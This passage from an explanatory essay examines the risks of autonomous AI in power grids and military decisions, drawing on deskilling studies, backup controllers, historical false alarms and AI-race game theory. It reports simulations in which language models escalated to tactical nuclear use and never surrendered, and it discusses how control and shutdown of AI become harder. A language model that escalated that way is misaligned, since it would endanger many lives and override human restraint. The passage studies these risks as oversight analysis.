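A later trial in Norway did remove the AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 procedures before, during and after its use. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill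 may be temporary.

The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out some loss of skill. Given its margin of error, the experienced doctors' detection rate could have fallen by about five percentage points, nearly as much as in Poland, or risen by about two. Doctors in both studies also kept performing colonoscopies, and the AI only pointed out possible growths. If an AI ran the grid alone, operators would stop doing most of the job, so they could lose much more skill.

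Human supervisors may keep some abilities longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. They could still handle the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. A grid operator taking over from an AI would mostly need the kinds of abilities the pilots had more trouble with.

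### Limits, backup controllers and drills

The simplest way for engineers to reduce the need for quick human reactions is to put fixed limits on what the AI can command, using a separate device that the AI can't change. The device might reject any instruction that moves a plant's output by more than 10 megawatts, which would stop a single absurd command, whatever its cause. But 900 permitted steps in an hour could still add up to 9,000 megawatts, so the device must also limit the total change. It can't help if the AI fails to act, and in an emergency it may block a large change that the AI needs to make at once. Tight limits can also remove much of the AI's everyday benefit, as they did in the grid simulation by Tapia and colleagues.

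Thapa and colleagues call a broader version of this approach *bounded deployment*. The AI gets only the permissions it needs, works in isolation from other systems, and needs a person's approval for certain actions. The company also keeps a way to undo changes, which can reverse a software setting but not a blackout.

A *backup controller* takes over when the system leaves a safe range. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) recommends pairing a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The Boeing 777 follows this principle, with a backup based on the older 747's control rules. Because the backup responds to the state of the aircraft or grid, whatever caused the failure, it can protect against faults in the complex controller that nobody has identified.

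The backup has to take over while recovery is still possible. Suppose frequency can fall by 0.05 Hz a second and the backup needs four seconds to stop the fall. To keep frequency above 59.70 Hz, where relays start disconnecting some customers, the backup must take over at 59.90 Hz. The AI therefore can't operate between 59.90 and 59.70 Hz, even when it could have restored the frequency by itself. Each unnecessary takeover also puts a worse controller in charge. And a backup that monitors only frequency won't detect that the AI is draining the batteries, or that both controllers are receiving false readings.

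*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by a working group at the International Society of Automation (ISA), describes a similar solution for some extremely high-impact systems. Engineers surrounded complex digital controllers with a logic device simple enough to test completely. Some consider about 20,000 lines of code the most that mathematical proof methods can handle, and modern controllers often have many more.

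A *staged rollout* would have contained the faulty CrowdStrike update, but it protects less well against design faults with rare triggers. If a company tries an AI on one of ten grids for a year, it has about a 63% chance of encountering a fault whose trigger occurs once a year on average, but only a 3% chance if the trigger occurs once every 30 years. Keeping the AI off the other nine grids for that year also forgoes $900 million if it would have saved each of them $100 million.

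Manual drills address the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or having them practise on a simulator. In the earlier example, an AI that acts alone saves $100 million a year more than one that only advises. An hour of manual control in each twelve-hour shift would give up about $8 million of that, and the company would also have to keep paying the operators. Simulators avoid the risk of practising on a live grid, but they can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses, and observed that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training.

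The company also needs to be able to restart the grid without the AI, which may run in a data centre, or depend on communications equipment, that has no power after a blackout. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) reports that the electricity companies restored power within hours by switching to manual operation. Practising such a restart wouldn't prevent an AI failure, but could greatly shorten the blackout that followed. Practice has little effect on the AI's daily performance, and most of the expense is in staff, training and equipment that the company hopes never to need.

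### The proposed bright lines

The ISA working group also proposed rules on which AI may act alone. Its briefing, which isn't an official ISA position, separates generative AI, including large language models, from other machine learning.

| How critical the controlled system is | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Guides the operator but takes no action alone | May act alone |
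| Middle | Recommends actions, and the operator decides | May act alone |
| Lowest | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

The "bright line" separates the top row from the rows below it. Grid balancing belongs in the top row because a failure could cause a spreading blackout, so the hypothetical vendor's general-purpose agent could only advise. This would fit NERC's existing requirement that certified operators staff the desk.

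The working group's reason is that generative AI is non-deterministic, meaning that it can respond differently to the same input, whereas other machine learning can be deterministic and therefore easier to test. Determinism does help engineers reproduce a failure and check whether they have fixed it, but a deterministic system can still make the same mistake every time. In one of the briefing's own examples, a machine-learning forecast overstates how much power an electric-vehicle charging station can safely draw, an operator follows it, and the local power line overloads and disconnects. The rules would allow a system of that kind to act without an operator.

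The group's membership may also have influenced where it drew the line. It included staff from NERC and Idaho National Laboratory, but most members came from companies that sell industrial equipment, many of which already offer machine-learning products. A better rule would also consider how far engineers can verify the system and how much damage it could do within its limits. Requiring a human decision-maker makes sense for an agent that nobody can fully test, but how much it helps depends on how often that person rejects bad advice.

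### Can backups make a complex system less safe?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that adding another backup does not always make a system safer. He considered serious accidents inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and where trouble spreads too fast for people to stop it. Safety devices add parts and therefore more possible interactions. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that designers had added for safety came loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

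Scott Sagan, a political scientist, extended the argument to people. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that a backup may fail from the same cause as the main system, that people take less care when they expect someone else to catch a mistake, and that organisations use the added safety to justify more risk. The 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* is an example of the last danger. Managers approved it in cold weather, relying partly on a second rubber seal in the booster joint, but the cold had stiffened both seals.

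High-reliability theorists reached a more optimistic conclusion by studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examined American aircraft carriers, where many people monitor each landing and even junior sailors can stop one. It attributed the carriers' good record to constant training, overlapping responsibilities and the freedom of people close to a problem to act on it. *High Reliability Management* (Roe and Schulman, 2008) found that skilled operators in the control room of CAISO, California's grid operator, kept an unstable grid working by improvising when formal procedures weren't enough.

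A backup system can reduce the overall risk while adding a risk of its own. Suppose the AI alone has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster. A backup controller stops 99% of those failures but has its own 0.01% yearly chance of causing a disaster by taking over when it shouldn't. The total yearly risk falls to about 0.011%, most of which comes from the backup.

| Arrangement | AI failures that get through | Disasters the backups cause | Total yearly chance |
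|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| AI and one backup | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.011% |
| AI and two independent backups | 0.00001% | 0.02% | 0.020% |

The first backup cuts the total risk to about a ninth, but adding the second almost doubles it. Perrow and Sagan are right that more redundancy isn't always safer, though their argument is much weaker against a single simple backup that rarely acts by mistake.

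The two schools also disagree about whether organisations learn from small errors. Sagan argued that leaders often hide these errors to avoid blame. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he found more near-accidents in the history of American nuclear weapons than high-reliability theory would predict. High-reliability theorists' best examples are organisations whose staff practise constantly and can speak up. If they are right, a grid company has a strong reason to keep its experienced team, because replacing it with an AI would remove the people who made the system reliable.

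### When can the company no longer switch the AI off?

A company may become dependent on AI without deciding to. The ISA briefing describes a fictional control room where operators find AI tools helpful, come to rely on them, and finally let them control circuit breakers because the tools are faster and make fewer mistakes. Each step is reasonable given the AI's record. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners lists such dependence as a risk, because operators may miss safety information that the AI has missed and lose the ability to run equipment without the AI.

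A company that has dismissed its human operators can't withdraw the AI until it has trained replacements. If training takes two years, the flawed AI considered earlier would have an 8% chance of causing a disaster in the meantime. A regulator might know the AI was dangerous and still be unable to order its removal, because running the grid without competent operators could be worse.

Changes to the grid can be harder to reverse than staff cuts. If the AI controls frequency very precisely, the company may keep fewer plants in reserve or connect equipment that needs faster control than people can provide. Even the original team might then be unable to run the grid. Fighter pilots already depend on computers in this way. Designers made the F-16 aerodynamically unstable so that it could manoeuvre better, and no pilot can fly it without its flight-control computers, so it needs redundant electronics.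 If those fail, the pilot can at least eject.

A grid company can test how much it depends on its AI by turning the AI off for a day in mild weather, with extra reserves ready, and repeating the test later in a more difficult season. It should then compare how long its operators can run the grid without the AI and how long it would take to repair or replace it. If the repair would take a month and the operators can cope for only a day, the company can't withdraw the AI safely, even if its contract lets it cancel at any time.

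## What has happened when machines shaped military decisions?

Armed forces have depended on computers in emergencies for decades, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of the failures almost minute by minute. None of the machines in the best-known cases used a trained AI model, but people had to decide within minutes whether to trust what a computer displayed, as the supervisors of an AI would.

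### False alarms at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD's computers combined data from satellites and radars and sent the results to other command posts, including the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. Test data simulating an attack had somehow entered the live system.

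According to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Carter, NORAD's staff could not tell immediately that the warning was false. But Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors, and officers there noticed contradictions within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, while radars that were working normally had detected none. The officers judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. By then it had already set off other precautions. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board.

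NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the exact fault. According to the GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million so that engineers would no longer run tests on the live system.

The next serious alarm, which had a different cause, began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later many more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Within about two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's display then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display next showed 200 missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had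 supposedly already landed. The emergency conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced a false warning of missile attack to a faulty chip. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending the other command posts a message formatted like a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some zeros to 2s. NORAD's own screens looked normal because they didn't show the outgoing messages.

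The officers had good reasons to dismiss the warning. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the reported attack differed between command posts. US senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that human judgement had worked and that the country had never been close to launching a nuclear war.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) is less reassuring. It argues that the officers could have ended the incident much sooner but kept following their checklists. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false missiles appeared again, and SAC restarted its bombers' engines. Starting the engines was a minor precaution that SAC could easily reverse, so it is weak evidence that anyone would have launched a nuclear attack. But it does show how much a display can influence people even when they know it is unreliable.

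The June error was also easier to recognise because the random 2s produced an absurd picture. An AI that summarised the sensor data might make a mistake that looked consistent and plausible on every screen, as the 1979 test data did at NORAD. Officers could then catch the mistake only by checking the sensors directly.

More automation could have helped by checking NORAD's outgoing messages against sensor data, but automating the response would have been extremely dangerous. Suppose serious false alarms occur twice a year and the chance of a real surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. Only about one alarm in 2,000 would be real, so a machine that retaliated after every alarm would probably start a war within a year.

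Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree greatly reduces this risk if their errors are independent. If two networks each produced two ten-minute false alarms a year, their alarms would overlap about once every 6,600 years. NORAD used satellites that detect a missile's heat and radars that track the missile itself. But the faults of 1979 and June 1980 arose in computers that handled the data after the sensors had collected it, so the second kind of sensor helped only because officers could see its data separately.

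People can also misinterpret a real object that two sensors have both detected. In March 1980, the possible path of a Soviet test missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers called an emergency conference and ended it five minutes later, after establishing that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*).

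### Petrov and the five missiles

Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The display showed one American missile launch, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. The sun, the base and the satellite happened to be almost perfectly aligned.

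Petrov expected any American attack to be massive, and reasoned that nobody would start a war with just five missiles. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) reports that the alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. Petrov had only minutes to decide, and told his superiors the alarm was false.

The popular claim that Stanislav Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably an exaggeration. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the warning, and Soviet plans called for retaliation only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. His judgement was still valuable, since he could not have known what his superiors would do if he confirmed the attack.

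Petrov's reasoning might have failed in another crisis. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a research rocket from Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Forden and colleagues explain that a single missile on that path could have been meant to explode high above the ground and blind the radars before a larger attack. Someone who assumed, as Petrov did, that a real attack would involve many missiles would have dismissed it.

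Russia's leaders probably had better evidence, because their satellites could show that no missiles had left the American land bases. They ended the alert after tracking the rocket for about ten minutes. More automation of this kind, with separate sensors used to check one another's warnings, would have helped Petrov too. The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle the year after his false alarm. But such protection needs maintenance, and by 2000 most of the satellites that had reassured Russia's leaders in 1995 had failed or reached the end of their service lives.

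### The Vincennes misread correct data

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly, and its recordings showed the plane climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter, descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

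The captain decided to fire about seven minutes after the airliner took off, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The airliner had left an airport that military aircraft also used, and it had not answered the ship's radio warnings. The crew knew that Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. People expected an attack and interpreted what they saw accordingly. An operator also probably picked up a military identification signal from an aircraft at the airport and mistook it for the airliner's.

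The equipment made these mistakes easier. It showed altitude as a number on a small screen, so an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Roberts and Dotterway (1995), in *The Vincennes Incident*, add that Aegis had given the airliner's original track number to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen accurate data for the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

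Here, a little more automation might have saved the airliner. A program could have displayed "climbing" in large letters or warned that the crew's description contradicted the radar. Whether automatic firing would have been safer is much less clear, because the outcome would have depended on the rule. A system that gave great weight to the civilian code and the climb would have spared the aircraft, but one that attacked anything that approached without answering would have shot it down. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat, so the error was avoidable even without new equipment.

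The Vincennes also shows why human approval may add less protection than it seems. The captain made the final decision, but he depended on what the crew told him. A person supervising an AI could be in the same position if everyone briefing them had misunderstood its output.

### Patriot's two mistaken shots

The two Patriot errors in 2003 involved different degrees of human control. On 23 March, the software classified a British Tornado as a missile designed to destroy radars, and a person approved the shot, which killed both airmen. On 2 April, another battery fired automatically and killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

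The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado found that Patriot's definition of an anti-radar missile was too broad, because it covered weapons from all over the world when only Iraq's mattered. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew could not easily check with anyone else, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

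Before the second shot, commanders had put Patriot launchers on standby to prevent another accident. Then a false ballistic missile appeared on the display. Scharre (2018) recounts in *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case the threat was real. The officer meant only to prepare for a decision, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

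Removing automatic mode would probably have prevented the second accident, though it might also have left crews too slow to stop a real missile. It would not have prevented the first. Better identification equipment and a working link to other radars would have helped with both, because either the software or the crew could have used the information.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said in its 2005 report on the Patriot missile system that about 60 batteries and 41,000 allied flights had given batteries millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even a very low error rate per encounter could therefore lead to a fatal accident. The board recommended giving operators more control, along with the displays and training to use it.

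### When only a machine is fast enough

Some attacks leave no time for a person to approve each shot. A ship's radar cannot see a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile 5 metres above it, the distance is about

4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 kilometres

A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 28 kilometres in about 90 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres a second does so in 31. Phalanx, the gun that protects American warships, can hit a missile only at very close range. The slower missile crosses the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, and the faster one in less than two. When missiles hit USS Stark in 1987, its Phalanx was on standby. In January 2024, the Phalanx on USS Gravely destroyed a missile fired from Yemen when it was about a mile from the ship.

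The expected losses also favour automatic fire. Suppose a missile that gets through kills 20 sailors on average and Phalanx stops half of them, saving ten lives per missile. If one shot in 100 mistakenly destroys an aircraft with two people on board, the expected loss is 0.02 lives per shot. These figures are invented, but automatic fire would still have the advantage if they changed considerably.

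Phalanx can still hit the wrong target. During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived.

Automation is acceptable here largely because the job is limited. Few harmless objects fly very fast and low towards a warship, and engineers can test the gun by firing at drones. The gun's short range limits what it can hit by mistake. The crew turns on automatic mode when an attack seems likely and can keep friendly aircraft away. A wrong shot may kill people, but it does not launch other weapons.

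Patriot also intercepts missiles, but it lacks some of these protections. It reaches much further than Phalanx and often shares the sky with airliners and friendly aircraft, so an error rate that is acceptable for Phalanx could be far too high for Patriot. A decision on nuclear retaliation may have to be made within the flight time of an intercontinental missile, which Hart and Goldwater put at about 30 minutes. That is very little time, though the officers of 1979 and 1980 needed only a few minutes to recognise a false alarm. Submarine missiles can arrive much sooner, which strengthens the argument for speed but leaves less time to discover an error.

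### What makes defence different from a power grid

An enemy can study a defence AI and plan an attack around the situations in which it fails, whereas a storm would expose a weakness in a grid's AI only by chance. Hart and Goldwater also worried that false data before a real attack could leave officers searching for a computer fault while the missiles approached. An enemy who knew that crews had learned to distrust their AI could exploit that distrust as easily as blind trust.

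Armed forces also have little experience of real attacks, which was part of Parnas's case against the missile shield. A grid AI could make almost eight million balancing decisions a year, whereas American Patriot batteries had only eleven engagements in the 2003 invasion by Hawley's count, nine against ballistic missiles and the two against friendly aircraft. Even eleven engagements without an error would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate was below about 24%. Exercises can supply many more cases, but their designers have to guess what the enemy will do.

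Switching off an AI system is often unsafe too. If a grid's AI behaves strangely, the company may be able to return to its old software. But a crew under attack may die if it switches off its missile defence, and may kill a friendly pilot if it doesn't.

The biggest difference may be that another automated system can react to yours. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found a book about flies on sale at Amazon for more than $23 million. One seller's program repeatedly set its price at 0.9983 times a competitor's, while the competitor's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each program worked as its owner intended, but together they raised the price by about 27% every round.

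The same can happen with force. If one side answers each attack with *a* times as much force and the other with *b* times as much, each full exchange multiplies the force by *a* × *b*. Suppose both answer with 10% more than they received:

1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and 1.21^25 ≈ 117

After 25 exchanges, the attacks are 117 times as strong. Leaders have 25 days to stop if each exchange takes a day, but only about four minutes if each takes ten seconds. Neither side could discover this escalation by testing its own system, because the result depends on the other side's rules, which are probably secret.

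The formula leaves out that in a real war, forces run out of weapons and people can agree to stop. It also shows how automation could calm a crisis. If one side's system responds with only 80% of the force it receives, the product is 0.88 and the exchange dies down. An automatic defence that reliably stops missiles could also give leaders time to think before retaliating. The danger comes mainly from letting fast systems strike back harder than they were hit.

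The United States and the Soviet Union could have had a similar problem in 1980. According to the National Security Archive, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces go on alert and respond in kind. An official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written to Carter that there should be no errors in such matters.

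The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a partly automated system for retaliating if an attack destroyed its leadership. It would act only under conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with leaders, and a few officers in a bunker still had to launch the rockets that transmitted the order. A system like this can reduce the pressure to fire early, because leaders know retaliation is possible even if they die. But it creates a new way for a false signal to contribute to a nuclear launch.

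### Wargames with people and language models

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame in which people acted for the United States, China and other countries in a future where autonomous weapons were common. Players signalled their resolve by changing how much autonomy their forces had. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed weapons might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, because attacking them means risking lives.

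The players used autonomy as a signal. Putting a weapon in automatic mode can make a threat more believable, because the enemy knows that people may not have time to hold back. It also removes a chance to prevent a mistake when a mistake would be most dangerous. But this was a wargame with imagined machines, so it cannot show how often such escalation would occur.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had the same language model run all eight fictional countries in each simulation. Over 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began without any conflict, and ran each combination ten times.

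All five models escalated to some degree, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their weapons, and in rare cases used nuclear ones. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the additional training that developers use to make models safer and more helpful, so its behaviour is a poor guide to finished products. Developers have long since replaced all five models.

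Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near the battlefield, in 95% of the games, but full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or fully gave in, though models sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, so a test without deadlines would have made it look safer than it was.

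Payne's simulation also included accidents that made some actions more severe than the model had chosen. Real crises have accidents too, but in the simulation the designer decided how often they happened and how much more severe they made an action. Different settings could have produced more or less escalation from the same models.

Nuclear weapons were used in 20 of 21 games, far too often to dismiss as chance. Many more games of the same kind would probably give a rate above 76%. That range accounts only for the small number of games and does not estimate the rate in a real crisis, where leaders can telephone each other, officers can refuse orders, and millions of people would die. A model may also choose differently because it recognises that the exercise is fictional. No government is known to have given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons.

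Comparing models with people in the same game helps to separate the models' behaviour from the effects of the scenario. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models made many of the same choices as the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Experts in a game don't face real consequences either, so even close agreement would not prove that a model was safe.

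Simulations are better at finding dangerous behaviour than at estimating how often it will occur. They would be more informative about a real deployment if they used the same system, data, permissions and human supervisors. An air force considering an AI adviser could, for example, replay the displays of 3 June 1980 without telling the crew they were false. It could then measure whether the AI's advice made the crew recognise the error sooner or start the engines faster.

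## Does a rival's adoption of AI justify accepting more risk?

A country that doubts an AI's reliability may deploy it anyway because it expects its enemies to use one. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, made this argument official policy in a memo of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He treats military AI as a race that the faster side wins, and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). An AI is imperfectly aligned if it sometimes pursues goals its owners did not intend.

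There is a good case for adopting AI quickly, because an armed force that adopts a tool early also discovers its faults early, and small gains compound. Suppose each round of trial and correction makes a force 5% more effective. After a year, a force that completes a round every week would be 12.6 times as effective as when it started, while one that completes a round every month would be only 1.8 times as effective. These figures are invented, and no force could improve at that rate for long, but they show why Hegseth told his staff to measure how quickly they adopt AI.

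Much of the strategy also concerns work in which mistakes do little harm. One of its seven leading projects, GenAI.mil, gives AI models to the department's three million staff, and an error in a draft report is rarely fatal. But another project covers AI for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. Hegseth applied the same sentence about imperfect alignment to both projects.

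He also ordered the department to put the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release. If a model ran for all 30 days without a harmful failure, the rule of three would show only that it fails less than about once every ten days. Simulations could cover more cases in that time, but Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department's directive on autonomous weapons is a policy, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, although the memo doesn't mention the directive.

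The Department of the Navy repeated the trade-off later in 2026. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the Navy's strategy calls for language models and AI agents on warships that keep working when an enemy jams communications. An "AI War Council" would approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance. Doing this in peacetime gives the council more time to think, but it would have to guess what the war will be like. If the AI fails while jamming has cut a ship off from the shore, only the ship's crew can take over.

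### A game with two players

A simple game shows when the argument for speed works. Two rival countries each choose whether to deploy a military AI. A country that deploys alone gains an advantage worth *a*, and its rival loses the same amount. If both deploy, the advantages cancel out. Each deployment also has a probability *p* of causing an accident, such as an unintended war, in which each country loses *c*.

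If the rival waits, a country gets 0 by waiting and *a* − *pc* by deploying. If the rival deploys, the country gets −*a* − *pc* by waiting and −2*pc* by deploying. Deploying is better by *a* − *pc* in both cases. A country that considers only its own interests should therefore deploy if *a* > *pc*, whatever its rival does.

With *a* = 10 and *c* = 1,000, the two sides are equal at *p* = 1%. The table shows one country's average result below and above that threshold.

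| Accident probability | Rival's choice | Result of waiting | Result of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Waits | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5% | Deploys | −15 | −10 |
| 2% | Waits | 0 | −10 |
| 2% | Deploys | −30 | −40 |

At 0.5%, both countries deploy and each loses 10, although neither would lose anything if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At 2%, waiting is better even if the rival deploys, because a second AI would add 20 to the country's expected losses from accidents and recover only 10 in lost advantage.

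Safer technology can therefore leave both countries worse off. If engineers reduced the accident probability from 2% to 0.9%, both countries would switch from waiting to deploying, and each would go from losing nothing to losing 18. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a similar finding by Fudenberg and Koh. In their model of two competing firms, the firms keep racing when the risk of disaster is low and stop when it is high.

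*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also separates the pressures behind a race, including the prize a company hopes to win from its competitors and the danger it imposes on them. Both appear in the game. At 0.5%, a country that deploys alone gains 5, while the two countries together lose 10. The rival therefore loses 15, of which 10 is the advantage the deploying country takes from it and 5 is its share of the accident risk.

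The game assumes that every gain comes at the rival's expense, which isn't always true. An AI that helps a ship survive missile attacks saves its crew without making the enemy's crews less safe. If each deployment also brought its owner a benefit of 12, both countries would be better off with AI at 0.5%, since the benefit would exceed the loss of 10.

### When a rival's choice matters

In this game, a rival's adoption of AI gives a country no reason to accept more risk, because the threshold for acceptable risk is 1% whether the rival deploys or waits. The threshold would rise only if falling behind hurt the country more than getting ahead helped it.

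In war, a country may lose more by being the only one without AI than it would gain by being the only one with it. A country that is already strong may gain little from a further lead, while one that can't stop an AI-guided attack could lose everything. Suppose being the only one without AI means a loss of 30 instead of 10. The country should then deploy only if the chance of failure is below 1% when its rival waits, but below 3% when its rival deploys, so in this case a rival's adoption does justify accepting more risk.

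But the change also makes restraint easier. At 2%, each country does best by copying the other. If both wait, neither loses anything or has a reason to deploy. If both deploy, each loses 40, but a country that gave up its AI alone would lose 50. Both can end up waiting if each convinces the other that it will wait. An official who insists that the enemy is certain to deploy makes that harder.

Governments have misjudged their rivals before. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead.

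### When safety slows a team down

In the game, countries either deploy or wait, but real countries can also deploy faster by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses how much safety to give up.

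Safety, *s*, is the chance, from 0 to 1, that the winner's AI does not cause a disaster. Each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team's capability is greater than the second team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can catch up by choosing *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

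*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which gives *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is half as strong, the chance falls to 60%. At *e* = 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. Evenly matched enemies are in the most danger because neither has a lead it can give up for safety.

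This suggests that reducing hostility can improve safety as much as better engineering can. A windfall clause, under which companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, would similarly help by giving them less to gain from winning. It is hard to imagine armies making an equivalent promise.

In the model, more safety always means less speed, and the first team to finish wins everything. Neither has to be true of military AI. An air-defence system that rarely fires at friendly aircraft is both safer and more useful, and an army that adopts a battle-planning tool six months late may still catch up.

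*Racing to the Precipice* also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how little safety it needs to sacrifice to win. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, found that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to slow down together. Both results can hold, because teams in the first model choose their safety once, while firms in the second keep deciding how fast to advance and can respond to what they learn about their rivals.

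People in an experiment behaved much as these models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants raced for at least five rounds, without knowing exactly when the game would end. Unsafe choices earned players more money immediately and sped up their progress, but made a later setback more likely for a player who won or tied. Falling behind led participants to choose the unsafe option. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show whether people would also risk a disaster that harms everyone.

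### The optimist moves first

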